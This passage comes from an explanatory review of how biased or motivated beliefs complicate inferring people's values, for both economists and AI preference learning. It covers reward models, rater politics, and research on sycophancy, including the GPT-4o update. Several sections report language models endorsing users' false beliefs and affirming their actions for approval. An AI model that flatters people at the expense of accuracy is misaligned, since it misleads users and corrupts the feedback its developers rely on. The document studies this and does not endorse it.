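*Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2023) proves this in two lines. If we replace the probabilities p with any others p′ that give every state some chance, and multiply each value in state s by p(s)/p′(s), the products of probability and value stay the same, so every choice does too. For example, a man who gave the ban a 40% chance of working would match Nina on every choice, including every bet, if everything were worth twice as much to him as to her when the ban works (0.4 × 2 = 0.8) and a third as much when it fails (0.6 × ⅓ = 0.2).

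The usual solution, from the statistician Leonard Savage, is to assume that values don't depend on the state of the world. Savage admitted in a letter that "the problem is serious, but I am willing to live with it". Even with this assumption, a researcher has to decide what counts as the same outcome in different states, and *State-Dependent Utilities* points out that this decision can change the probabilities inferred from a person's bets. For example, the researcher could hold constant either a dollar or the amount of safety a dollar buys, and would infer different beliefs from the same bets.

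For a small bet on a handgun ban, a dollar is probably worth about the same whether the ban works or fails, so the cost of locks shouldn't matter much. Loyalty is a bigger worry, because a committed supporter may hate making money from the ban's failure, and her bets would then overstate her confidence. Tsakas notes that psychological explanations of political polarisation, such as motivated reasoning and favouritism towards one's own group, typically rely on state-dependent utility.

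The economist Kenneth Arrow claimed that in such cases no observations could separate tastes from beliefs. Karni and Schmeidler thought this depended on what could be observed, and added a second set of preferences about what people would choose if the chances were different. For example, a football fan might decide, before hearing the forecast, to watch the game on television if the chance of rain is 10% or more. If the fan's tastes are the same in both sets of preferences, and the fan cares about the outcome in every state, only one set of probabilities fits the fan's choices. A researcher could similarly ask Nina what she would pay for a ban with a 10% chance of working. If she says 0.5, she values a working ban at 5, and her actual limit of 4 then implies she believes the ban has an 80% chance of working.

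Baccelli argues that any complete solution has to go beyond people's actual choices in this way. But the answers are hypothetical, and someone who can't accept the 10% even for the sake of argument will give a misleading answer.

Tsakas also uses real bets, but on a related event instead of the outcome itself. In his example, a woman's husband is paralysed, and money would be worth more to her if he recovered, which would distort her bets on his recovery. She knows that he was in a trial that gave him a 50% chance of receiving an experimental drug and a 50% chance of receiving a placebo. Once she knows whether he has recovered, she has no reason to care which he received, so her bets about the drug are reliable. Suppose they show that she would put the chance that he received the drug at 60% if he recovers and 30% if he doesn't. She must then believe that he has a two-thirds chance of recovering,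 because only that figure gives 50% overall (⅔ × 60% + ⅓ × 30%). The method needs an event that is related to the outcome but that the person doesn't otherwise care about. Such events may be hard to find in politics, where people often care about the evidence for a policy as well as its results.

### Goals and mistakes

Nina and Omar at least reason correctly from their beliefs. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe a person as a reward function, which covers everything she wants, and a "planner", which turns those wants into actions and includes all her biases. They then ask whether an observer who knows what she would do in every situation can work out the two parts.

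Behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function, because some planner could always ignore the reward and still produce the observed behaviour. Whatever a system did on a person's behalf, some reward function would fit all the behaviour it had seen and make its actions at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake. Watching the person in more situations would not necessarily help.

Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward function and the planner. By this measure, some of the simplest explanations of Nina's behaviour are absurd:

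- She wants nothing, and supports any ban that costs less than 4 by reflex.
- She wants only to perform whatever action she is performing, and always succeeds.
- She wants to avoid every action she performs, and always fails.

Each program needs little more than a record of what she does. A realistic explanation must also specify the strength of each of her biases, so it will probably be longer. Simplicity also can't be used to distinguish a realistic explanation from its exact opposite, in which Nina wants crime to rise but always chooses the worst way to achieve it, because the opposite program needs only a couple of extra minus signs.

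There is a proof that the absurd explanations exist, but the claim that realistic ones are longer rests on informal arguments, and program length depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann also accept that people judge one another's wants and mistakes all the time and often agree. They conclude that people must share some assumptions that don't come from observation alone, and they call these normative assumptions. One might be that people usually try to get what they want and often succeed.

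An assumption like that would rule out the absurd explanations, but it wouldn't help a learner distinguish Nina from Omar, since both are ordinary people pursuing an ordinary goal. The learner would also need to know what each of them believes. It could ask them, but their answers are behaviour too, so it would also have to assume the answers are sincere. That assumption is fairly safe when people have no reason to misreport their beliefs.

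### Inferring beliefs and goals together

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys methods in economics and machine learning for inferring beliefs or goals from behaviour. Behaviour alone does not determine both, so each method has to add an assumption.

A common assumption is that people's beliefs are accurate. If the ban's true chance of working is 10%, this assumption gives both Nina and Omar a value of 4/0.1, or 40. A system that used this value would support the ban at any cost up to 4, exactly as they do now. Even if it knew much more about crime than they do, that knowledge wouldn't improve its decision, because the method has counted their mistake as part of their values.

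Another approach is to assume the goal is known. Economists have assumed that professional tennis players want to win the game when they serve, and used this to estimate what the players believe about where to serve. In politics, though, a value learner is usually trying to find out what the goal is.

Watching the same person in two environments can also help. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that this reveals the person's rewards, up to a constant, if actions have sufficiently different effects in each. But the learner has to know what the person believes about each environment. If Nina gives every city's ban an 80% chance, the learner gains nothing by watching her vote in several cities.

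In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) infer a person's beliefs before their goals. They observe the person doing tasks with known goals and find the beliefs about what their actions will do that best explain the behaviour. They then use these beliefs to infer the person's goals in other tasks. They say that inferring both at once is possible in principle but usually too difficult in practice.

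Even when a person's goal is known, a single task isn't enough to infer their beliefs, because any action makes sense if they believed it would lead straight to the goal. Using several tasks avoids this, because the same beliefs have to explain the behaviour in all of them. Reddy and colleagues also tried assuming that people's beliefs are fairly close to reality. In simulations, a standard method learned the wrong rewards from users with mistaken beliefs, but learned accurate ones when it used the estimated beliefs. In a study with 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, the estimated beliefs explained the players' actions better than the game's real physics did.

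This method assumes that a person's beliefs stay the same from task to task. That is reasonable for beliefs about how a joystick works, but motivated reasoning can depend on the topic, as it did in Kahan's experiment with handguns and skin cream. A learner that estimated Nina's judgement from her views on skin creams could be quite wrong about how she judges gun laws.

Lang and Forré accept that nobody can model a rater's beliefs exactly, so they look for models flexible enough to represent every reward and all the feedback that the true model would allow. This is less demanding for developers, but to cover motivated beliefs, such a model would have to allow a rater's beliefs to change with the rater's values.

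### A biased user in one world, an unbiased user in another

In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) study whether an AI system can detect a user's bias by watching her choices. In their model, a multi-armed bandit, the user repeatedly picks one of several options, or "arms", each with an unknown chance of success. She starts with a prior belief about each arm and updates it by Bayes' rule. To choose, she draws one plausible success rate for each arm at random from her current beliefs and picks the arm with the highest draw. She therefore favours the arms that look best but still tries the ones she is unsure about.

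The bias affects what she perceives, so she may see a failure as a success and then reason correctly from what she saw. The AI system sees her choices, but not the results or how she interpreted them.

If the distortion is fixed, it has two parts: u, the chance that she sees a success as a success, and v, the chance that she sees a failure as a success. Then:

perceived success rate = u × true rate + v × (1 − true rate)

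Suppose a biased user notices every success but mistakes half of her failures for successes. Arms that succeed 60% and 20% of the time will look to her like arms that succeed 80% and 60% of the time. An unbiased user with the same prior, whose arms actually succeed 80% and 60% of the time, would perceive the same pattern of results. Their choices depend only on what they perceive, so the two users will behave identically however long the system watches. Biechy and colleagues prove that no method based on choices alone can identify the biased user better than guessing. In simulations, standard classifiers were right about 50% of the time, even after 800 choices.

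If a success means that the user enjoyed the result, the unbiased user is someone with different tastes from the biased one. The theorem then implies that a fixed bias can look exactly like a preference, but only when the results are hidden. In the simulations, an observer who saw the results could tell the users apart. Crime figures are public, so a learner would have more evidence to work with for beliefs about gun laws than for private enjoyment.

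Biechy and colleagues also study a form of confirmation bias in which the more confident the user is in an arm, the more likely she is to see its failures as successes, so she can get stuck on a poor arm forever. In one simulation, biased users lost 17 times as much as unbiased ones over 1,000 choices.

This kind of bias is easier to expose. The system can make one arm fail repeatedly, whatever its true success rate. An unbiased user learns that the arm has stopped working and leaves it, while a biased user explains the failures away and stays. If the bias is strong enough, the observer can identify the user's type from her next choice after a long enough run of forced failures, with as little error as the observer wants. In simulations, 16 forced failures in a row separated the two types almost completely. When the system had to wait for users to choose the arm themselves, separating them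 took 27 rounds.

Forced failures don't expose every bias. They reveal nothing if the user sometimes misses a success but never mistakes a failure for one. Biechy and colleagues leave open whether choices alone could reveal confirmation bias, and which interventions would expose a fixed distortion that makes failures look like successes. They also haven't tested the method on people. They expect 16 failures in a row would drive real users away, and they think developers should never fabricate results. They suggest using real counter-evidence instead, in low-stakes settings and with the user's consent.

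The test also compares users who start with the same beliefs. An unbiased user with a much stronger prior would also keep choosing the arm after 16 failures, much as in Little's proof that a motive can look exactly like a prior. And the bias in this model comes from what the user expects rather than what she wants, so a test like this could show that Nina resists evidence against the ban, but not that she does so because she wants the ban to work.

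### Nina's value under each account

Suppose a researcher now asks Nina what she believes, and she says 80%. What her choices reveal about her values depends on what lies behind that answer:

| Behind the stated 80% | Calculation | Value of a fall in crime |
|---|---|---|
| An honest belief based on her sources | 4 / 0.8 | 5 |
| A sincere belief shaped by a wish or by group loyalty | 4 / 0.8 | 5 |
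| A show of support by someone who acts on 40% | 4 / 0.4 | 10 |
| A sincere belief, but supporting the ban is itself worth 2 to her | (4 − 2) / 0.8 | 2.5 |
| A single attitude with no separate belief | None | No answer |

Researchers can still recover values here when a belief is motivated, as long as the belief is sincere and they measure it. Nina's choice depends on the belief she holds, however she came to hold it, so dividing by 0.8 gives her true value. This works whether Kunda, Kahan or their critics are right about where the belief came from.

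The researcher has to measure the belief accurately, especially when the believed probability is low. If someone thinks the ban has a 10% chance and would pay up to 0.5, her value is 0.5 / 0.10 = 5. If the researcher records her belief as 5%, her value will appear to be 10.

An insincere answer is more dangerous because it can make the learner confident in the wrong conclusion. If Nina says 80% to support her side but acts on 40%, her real value is 10. A learner that believed her would infer a value of 5 and oppose the ban at a cost of 0.7, although her values favour it.

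*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) contains a test for this problem, designed for language models, that researchers could also try on people. If a person acts on the belief she states, then once we know that belief, we should learn nothing more about what is true from how she acts. Suppose Nina gives each of a hundred policies an 80% chance of working. If the ones she is willing to pay for succeed much more often than the others, she may be acting on something she hasn't told us, or she may just happen to care more about the policies that were likelier to work. The test also needs many cases with known results, which are rare for gun laws.

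If affirming the belief is valuable to Nina in itself, perhaps because her friends approve, her choice has a further term:

support the ban if probability × value + value of showing support > cost

If showing support is worth 2 to Nina, a fall in crime is worth only 2.5. A researcher could separate the two values by changing the probability that the ban reduces crime, since her friends' approval doesn't depend on it. Nina would pay up to 4 for a ban with an 80% chance of working and up to 2.25 for one with a 10% chance. The most she would pay falls by 1.75 when the probability falls by 0.7, so a fall in crime is worth 1.75/0.7, or 2.5, to her.

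Whether a system should count the 2 depends on how she gets it. If she gets it from speaking up for the ban, she gets it whether or not the ban passes, and a ban with a 10% chance is worth only 0.25 to her. But if she would be pleased to see her city take a stand against guns even if crime stayed the same, that is a reason to pass the ban.

If Nina has only a single attitude towards the ban, a system could only follow her choices, but the correction studies make such a single attitude unlikely for most factual beliefs.

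### Noise, a pattern to model, or a limit

Standard reward models treat bias as noise. The best argument for this is that random errors cancel out. If a thousand people share Nina's value of 5 and their beliefs are scattered evenly around the true 10%, the average cost they accept will be 0.5, which is correct. If errors cancel, developers don't need a theory of how people go wrong, and they may be right to do without one on the many topics where people have no stake in the answer.

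But averaging doesn't remove a bias that everyone shares. If a common wish leads all thousand people to believe 80%, the average will be 4. Ghafouri and colleagues found that even the inconsistency in raters' answers was biased in particular directions, unlike random noise.

The alternative is to model the bias. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated decision problems and found that treating a systematic bias as noise could be worse than learning nothing from the person. But a learner with the correct model of the bias could infer more from an irrational person than from a perfectly rational one.

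Nina's example shows how this is possible. Suppose a learner knew that each point of value raises a person's belief in the ban by 16 percentage points. Then value × (0.16 × value) = 4, so Nina's value must be 5 and her belief 80%. The learner could infer both from her choices alone because her bias ties her belief to her value. But if the true figure were 4 percentage points, the same choices would imply a value of 10 and a belief of 40%. The learner therefore needs an accurate estimate of the bias, which psychologists can't yet provide for any political belief.

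Some researchers regard bias as a limit of principle, because no amount of behaviour can show where a person's values end and her errors begin. Armstrong and Mindermann give the general argument, and *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves a similar result for the comparisons that developers collect from raters. It allows a rater to pay limited attention and to have a default answer:

log-odds of choosing A = attention × (reward of A − reward of B) + default

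If 73% of raters choose A, the log-odds are about 1. The raters may have paid full attention and A may be one point better, or the answers may be equally good and the raters may lean towards A by default because it sounds like their own side. Any set of rewards fits the data perfectly when paired with some set of defaults, so neither more comparisons of the same kind nor a larger reward model would show which explanation is correct.

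This settles the question for a learner that sees only choices. A learner that also has measured beliefs and hypothetical choices can easily tell Nina and Omar apart if they answer sincerely. The remaining question is which influences on a belief count as errors. When Adam gives his old friend John the benefit of the doubt about the cocaine, an observer could call it a bias or a part of friendship that Adam would not want to lose, and no experiment can determine which description a system should act on. Nina's case is easier because, if she supports the ban to reduce crime, she has her own reason to want to know that it probably won't.

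## How far raters' beliefs and identities shape preference data

A rater comparing two AI answers about a handgun ban might prefer one because of what she believes about bans, because she shares the outlook of a political group, or because she wants its conclusion to be true. Researchers have changed raters' beliefs in an experiment and compared ratings from people with different politics. But no published study seems to have changed what raters want while giving them all the same information, so the evidence that motivated reasoning affects preference data is mostly indirect.

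### What raters think the system can do

The clearest evidence concerns beliefs about the AI system itself. In the car example from Dandekar and colleagues, a rater chooses between a short road along a cliff and a longer, safer one. They model her choice with the usual logistic formula, but replace the reward with an "advantage", A, which depends on how she expects the car to drive:

chance of choosing the cliff road = 1 / (1 + e^−α(A_cliff − A_long))

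For each road, A is how much better it is for the car to take that road and then drive as the rater expects than to choose for itself. α measures how reliably she picks the option she thinks is better. Suppose α is 1, the time saved by taking the cliff road has a value of 1, and going over the edge has a value of −20. A rater who expects a 1% chance of going over considers the cliff road 0.8 better than the other road and chooses it 69% of the time. A rater with the same values who expects a 10% chance considers it 1 worse and chooses it 27% of the time.

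To test whether such beliefs affect real ratings, the researchers recruited 259 people and randomly assigned them to three groups. One group watched a simulated car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and the third saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips of legal driving, in which one car drove faster and the other more cautiously. After removing people who failed attention checks, the researchers analysed 46 people per group, using only the answers they were extremely confident about.

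People who had seen the crash preferred the cautious clips more than people who had seen the good driving (p = .015). The effect was small. In a random pair with one person from each group, the one who had seen the crash would be the more cautious about 65% of the time, counting ties as half. The group that saw no video did not clearly differ from either. Written comments suggest that the crash lowered people's opinion of the car's skill, but it may also have made accidents more vivid and so raised the value they put on safety.

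Raters' mistakes about a system's abilities can make the trained system worse. In a simulation, an agent had to cross a grid without falling off a cliff. An agent that never took random steps earned 7.9 points on average when the simulated raters knew this, but 3.5 when they thought it took random steps 10% of the time. But accurate beliefs were not always best. When the agent did take random steps 10% of the time, it earned more if the raters thought it never did (3.1) than if they knew the truth (1.5).

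The beliefs in this experiment are about the skill of a simulated car. People's friends don't expect them to take a side on that, so the beliefs have no connection with identity. The experiment is evidence that beliefs affect preference data, but not that loyalty affects beliefs.

### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. One possible cause is that raters prefer answers that agree with the user. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for this preference in 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public set of comparisons from the AI company Anthropic. GPT-4 labelled each pair for 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, and a statistical model predicted from these labels which answer the rater had chosen, with 71% accuracy. Whether an answer matched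 the user's views was consistently among the best predictors. But no single feature changed the probability that a rater would choose an answer by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful answers.

A newer analysis, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the preference for agreement is weak and varies between datasets. The study used a language model to grade how much answers agreed with users in HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena collects votes from people who compare models on a public website, and Community Alignment collects comparisons from annotators in five countries. The gap in the next table is the share of comparisons won by the answer that agreed more with the user, minus the share won by the answer that agreed less.

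| Dataset | Gap overall | Gap when the user made a sound factual claim | Gap when the user made a wrong claim about a moral or personal matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6% | +14.5% | +3.4% |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6% | +14.2% | +23.4% |
| Community Alignment | +1.5% | +4.1% | −2.3% |

Much of this preference is harmless, because users who are right deserve agreement. The 23.4% for Chatbot Arena is more troubling because people there usually rate answers to their own questions. The user's opinion is therefore also the rater's, and a rater who rewards agreement may be defending her own view. She may also think the agreeing answer is correct, or find it more polite. The three datasets differ in their raters, topics and instructions, so comparing them can't show which explanation is right. The gaps are also unadjusted, so agreeable answers may have won partly for other reasons, such as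 being clearer.

### How a small tilt becomes a large one

Training can turn raters' slight preference for answers that agree with the user into a much stronger one in the model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this happens. They consider pairs of answers, one endorsing a user's false belief and the other correcting it, and average, over all pairs, the log-odds that raters choose the endorsing answer. If this average is above zero and the reward model can reproduce the raters' choices, the reward model will give endorsing answers higher rewards on average than correcting ones.

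In the ideal case, training on those rewards then gives each answer this probability:

new probability = old probability × e^(β × reward), divided by the total over all answers

Here β sets how strongly training favours reward over staying close to the original model. Suppose the original model endorses a certain false belief in 20% of its answers, and raters choose an endorsing answer over a correcting one 55% of the time. If all endorsing answers share one reward and all correcting answers share another, the endorsing reward is higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. Each extra unit of β then multiplies the odds of endorsement by 0.55/0.45, or about 1.22.

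| Strength of training (β) | Answers that endorse the false belief |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 23% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 20 | 93% |

The raters were almost evenly split, but with strong enough training the model endorses the false belief nearly every time.

A reward model can favour correcting a false belief on average even when raters lean towards endorsing it in most pairs. Suppose raters choose the endorsing answer 55% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but the endorsing answer in the tenth is so bad that only 5% choose it. The average log-odds of choosing endorsement is then about −0.11, which favours correction. Under strong training, however, a few endorsing answers with very high rewards can outweigh this average. If the original model almost never endorses the false belief, training has few endorsing answers to amplify.

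Shapira and colleagues also tested public reward models on factual questions in which a user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer. For each question, the reward models scored 64 endorsing and 64 correcting answers. The endorsing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the questions. When the researchers generated several answers and kept the one with the highest score, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the rest. This supports their account of amplification, but it doesn't show that raters caused the higher scores for endorsing answers, because the researchers tested finished reward models.

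Raters may prefer answers that agree with the user partly because they share the user's mistake. If so, this preference should be stronger when the person who wrote the question also rates the answers. That would help explain the Chatbot Arena figure, but it is still a conjecture.

### The GPT-4o update and current models

OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, is consistent with the conjecture but doesn't test it. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made the model noticeably more sycophantic, and began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give to replies to their own messages. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had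 been holding sycophancy in check. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, so nobody can say how much of the effect came from the ratings.

Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the company's release checks specifically measured sycophancy, and users in small trials seemed to like the new version. So the user preference that may have helped cause the problem also helped the update pass its checks.

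Sycophancy is still common. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, repeatedly challenged GPT-5.4-mini's answers to factual questions. The model was 60% accurate with no special instructions and 82% accurate when told to put accuracy before agreement.

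Naveed and Fain then randomly assigned about 400 people to use different versions of the model, either to discuss policies such as a ban on single-use plastics or to get feedback on an email. People rated the more accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other versions, and as less trustworthy than the standard one. Because assignment was random, this is good evidence that a more accurate model can get lower ratings. But that version also pointed out problems in people's reasoning, and people can dislike criticism without wanting any particular conclusion to be true.

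### Politics and attitudes

Raters with different politics also label the same text differently. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, asked 641 Americans how offensive and how racist they found 15 short posts, and measured their politics and attitudes. For the five posts with anti-Black content, the correlations were:

| Rater's score | Correlation with rating the posts as racist |
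|---|---|
| Belief that hate speech is harmful | +.53 |
| Conservative politics | −.44 |
| Support for the freedom to say offensive things | −.47 |
| Racist beliefs | −.57 |

All three attitudes predicted the ratings better than political leaning did. Conservative raters were also more likely to rate posts in African American English as toxic. In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six raters per post, as in ordinary data collection. Raters' attitudes again predicted their ratings, so the labels in such a dataset depend partly on who rates each post.

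These correlations can't show why the raters differed. Like Kahan's value scales, two of the attitude scales partly measure factual beliefs. One covers whether hate speech harms its targets, and the other, which measures racist beliefs, includes denying that racial inequality exists. A rater who thinks such posts do little harm may give them low ratings for that reason, whether or not she wants that to be true.

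In more recent studies, political opponents have sometimes agreed about AI answers. For Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 Americans judged the slant of anonymous answers from 24 language models on 30 political topics. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models leaned towards Democratic views. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on only 18 of the 30 questions. An answer that seems slanted can still be accurate.

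*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) reports a similar pattern for Community Notes, in which users of the social network X write and rate short fact-checks. Raters on the left, right and centre all found notes written by language models more helpful than notes written by people. The difference was largest in the centre, at about 10 percentage points, and smallest on the right. However, X infers raters' viewpoints from their ratings of earlier notes, so these groups are not an independent measure of political identity.

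Raters' own opinions seem to matter more when an AI system takes a side. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) had people talk to a chatbot that either validated or challenged their views. Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy* reports that the researchers assigned the chatbots at random and that the topics included gun control. People saw the agreeing chatbot as unbiased and the disagreeing one as highly biased. They may have been defending their opinions, but someone who is sure that gun control works also has an honest reason to suspect a chatbot that argues against it. The same problem affects experiments in which researchers switch a study's result.

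Raters differ in consistency as well as in politics. Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. A developer who compared two groups of raters could mistake a difference in consistency for a difference in values.

### Values that come from the base model

A reward model may also lean one way because of what its base model, the language model that developers build it on, had already learned from text. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had 10 leading reward models score every word or word fragment in their vocabularies as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Reward models built on Meta's Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual goals, such as "freedom" and "success", while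 those built on Google's Gemma did so for words about relationships, such as "love".

To test whether the raters caused the difference, the researchers trained Llama and Gemma reward models on identical comparisons. With about 77,000 comparisons, the difference shrank early in training and then leveled off. Eliminating it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more, and even then reward models built on a third family, Alibaba's Qwen, differed from both. Another team's Llama and Gemma reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons, though that team used a training method that may preserve more of the base model.

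If two reward models trained on the same choices score freedom differently, the raters can't be the reason. Developers who infer raters' values from a reward model could therefore attribute to them values they never expressed. The base model could explain some of the tilt that Shapira and colleagues found in finished reward models, but it can't explain the gaps that Bhattacharjee and colleagues found, because those came from people's choices. Christian and colleagues studied preferences between words rather than agreement with users, so nobody yet knows how much sycophancy comes from the base model.

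### Language models as raters

Developers increasingly use language models to compare answers. Models have no friendships to protect, so they might seem immune to identity-protective cognition. In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on four earlier experiments on political motivated reasoning, including the one about an American energy law. They did not assign the models a political identity. None of the models closely followed the human pattern. The average correlation with people's answers ranged from −0.08 to 0.42, where 1 would mean the same ranking of conditions.

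This doesn't make the models good raters. They agreed with people about which side had the stronger arguments in at most half of the conditions. Several refused to answer so often that the researchers left them out of some comparisons. Many of the ten were small models that developers have since replaced, so current models may do better.

Political differences can return if developers give model raters political roles, perhaps to represent a range of users. In *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (2026), models playing left- or right-leaning people endorsed messages in a more polarised way than models without a political role. A model may also adapt to the user. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* and found that sensitivity to a user's stated opinion did not predict sensitivity to the user's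 identity, so developers who check a model rater for only one could miss the other.

The instructions given to a model rater can also introduce sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model judge answers by values such as supportiveness and empathy, then trained a small model on its scores. The small model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than one whose judge was told to play those values down. The researchers had picked values that seemed likely to have this effect. Randomly chosen values increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

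Replacing human raters with models may remove the pressure of group loyalty, but it adds biases from the models' training and instructions. Using one model for every comparison also repeats its errors throughout the data, whereas human raters at least differ from one another. *Two Wrongs, No Right (2026)*, which examines models' bias towards socially desirable answers, recommends checking the models' labels against a sample with known correct answers. This is much harder for questions like whether a gun ban would work, because people disagree about the correct answer.

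### The missing experiment

Dandekar and colleagues changed what raters believed, and the raters' choices changed. To measure the effect of motives, researchers would have to give all raters the same information and change what they want.

Researchers could adapt the charity experiment proposed earlier, which randomly gives some people a reason to hope that a handgun ban worked and others a reason to hope that it failed. Each rater would compare two AI answers that reach opposite conclusions but are equally long, polite and well argued, and would then say how likely it is that the ban worked. The payment to the charity would depend only on what the ban did, so raters could not increase it by choosing a particular answer.

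If the two groups differed in both their choices and their stated beliefs, the wish would probably have changed what raters believed, although some raters might state beliefs they don't hold. If only their choices differed, raters would seem to be rewarding welcome answers without being convinced by them. A developer could try to correct for the first effect by measuring beliefs, but those measurements would not reveal the second.

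With one comparison per rater, the study would need about 1,600 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a difference of 5 percentage points in their choices. A difference of that size is worth detecting because a 55% preference for agreement was enough to produce the large shifts in the amplification example. Researchers could also train a separate reward model on each group's choices, starting both from the same base model so that inherited values could not explain a difference between them.

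## Ways of collecting and modelling judgements that keep facts and values apart

Nobody has measured how much raters' wishes distort preference data, but researchers have proposed several ways to limit the distortion. Most of these proposals come from work on politics, social media or AI oversight, and each relies on an assumption about why people's judgements go wrong.

### Separate questions

The simplest proposal is to ask about facts and values separately. Ben and Cal both reject the handgun ban, but if a questionnaire also asks how the ban would affect crime, Ben will say it probably wouldn't reduce it and Cal will say it probably would. The method requires people to have factual beliefs distinct from their values and to report them sincerely, but it works even if a wish produced those beliefs.

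The wording of a factual question can affect the answers. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, tested notes that Twitter users had written to correct misleading posts. People who saw a note were about 26% less likely to agree with the post's main claim, but their ratings of the post's accuracy did not clearly change. The researchers suspect that some people accepted that the claim was wrong but still called the post accurate because they felt it expressed a larger truth. Raters asked which of two AI answers is "more accurate" could do the same, so developers would learn more by asking about a specific claim. They should also ask about facts before values, since Barron and colleagues found that the reverse order widened political disagreement over facts.

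Another option is to ask raters for their reasons. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) collected 350 comparisons of a simulated robot's routes, with tags such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path" to explain each choice. A robot trained on the choices alone reached its goal safely in 66.7% of runs, and adding the reasons raised this to 73.3%. But training without the reasons did about as well (75.0%) when it used a standard technique that discourages large or rapidly changing rewards.

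Stated reasons could still help tell Ben from Cal, if they are the real ones. Cal might hide that he wants to carry a gun and say instead that the ban would fail, because he thinks this sounds more persuasive. And if Kunda is right, people often believe the case they have built for what they want. Developers could check by asking raters whether they would choose differently if their stated reason turned out to be false. Someone who opposes the ban only because they think it would fail should say yes.

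### Hiding the conclusion or the label

Developers could have raters judge the quality of an argument before revealing its conclusion or which party supports it. This should help if bias starts when people see which side the information favours, as both Ditto and Kahan would expect. Celniker and Ditto's blinding experiments support this, since prior views affected people's ratings of a study less when they didn't know its result.

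Hiding a conclusion or a party label also hides information that people can honestly use, so developers who remove a party label from a policy should explain what the policy does.

It is also hard to hide the conclusion of most AI answers. An answer that recommends a handgun ban consists largely of arguments for the ban, so a rater will soon guess the conclusion. The method is better suited to judging parts of an answer, such as its description of a study. Developers could collect one rating before showing the conclusion and another afterwards. If a rater's scores regularly fell when the conclusion went against her side, developers would know that conclusions affect her ratings, though not why.

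### Warning people about party labels

Diogo Ferrari's *Can Awareness Disrupt Partisan Bias In Policy Evaluation?*, which the *Journal of Politics* accepted in 2025, tests whether a warning can reduce this bias. It is a registered report, a study whose plan a journal reviews before the data are collected. In the study, 798 American adults considered eight policies, from the minimum wage to obscure budget reforms. Some learned which party supported each policy. Some also read a warning that parties sometimes back policies their own voters would reject after careful thought, and that relying on party endorsements can be misleading.

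The endorsements had a strong effect, reversing the majority view among a party's supporters on some of the less familiar policies. The warning reduced the effect of a Republican endorsement on Republicans by 13.8 percentage points and that of a Democratic endorsement on Democrats by 6 points, although the evidence for the second figure is weaker. It made no clear difference in some other conditions. According to the abstract, which Lewis (2025) reprints in *Changing Parties*, the warning also made people less confident that they could infer a policy's contents from the party supporting it.

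Ferrari thinks the warning helps people who use party labels as a shortcut, but not those who follow their identity. But the warning is also evidence about the labels. Someone who learns that endorsements are less reliable than she thought should give them less weight, even if she was never biased. So the result doesn't show that people noticed a bias in themselves, which Kunda's account suggests would be difficult. Some participants may also have guessed what the researcher hoped to find.

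Developers could easily add a warning to raters' instructions, but this one was about labels. It might not help Ben, who has doubted gun bans for years and knows what his friends think without seeing a label.

### Giving suspect comparisons less weight

Developers can also leave the raters alone and change how a reward model learns from their choices. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, start from a common version of the Bradley–Terry formula, which multiplies the difference in reward by a number, β. This number measures how reliably people choose the answer with the higher reward, and developers normally use one value for every comparison. Horter and colleagues have a language model estimate D, the probability that a particular choice reflects a cognitive bias, and set β for that choice accordingly:

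β = 1 / (1 + e^−k(θ − D))

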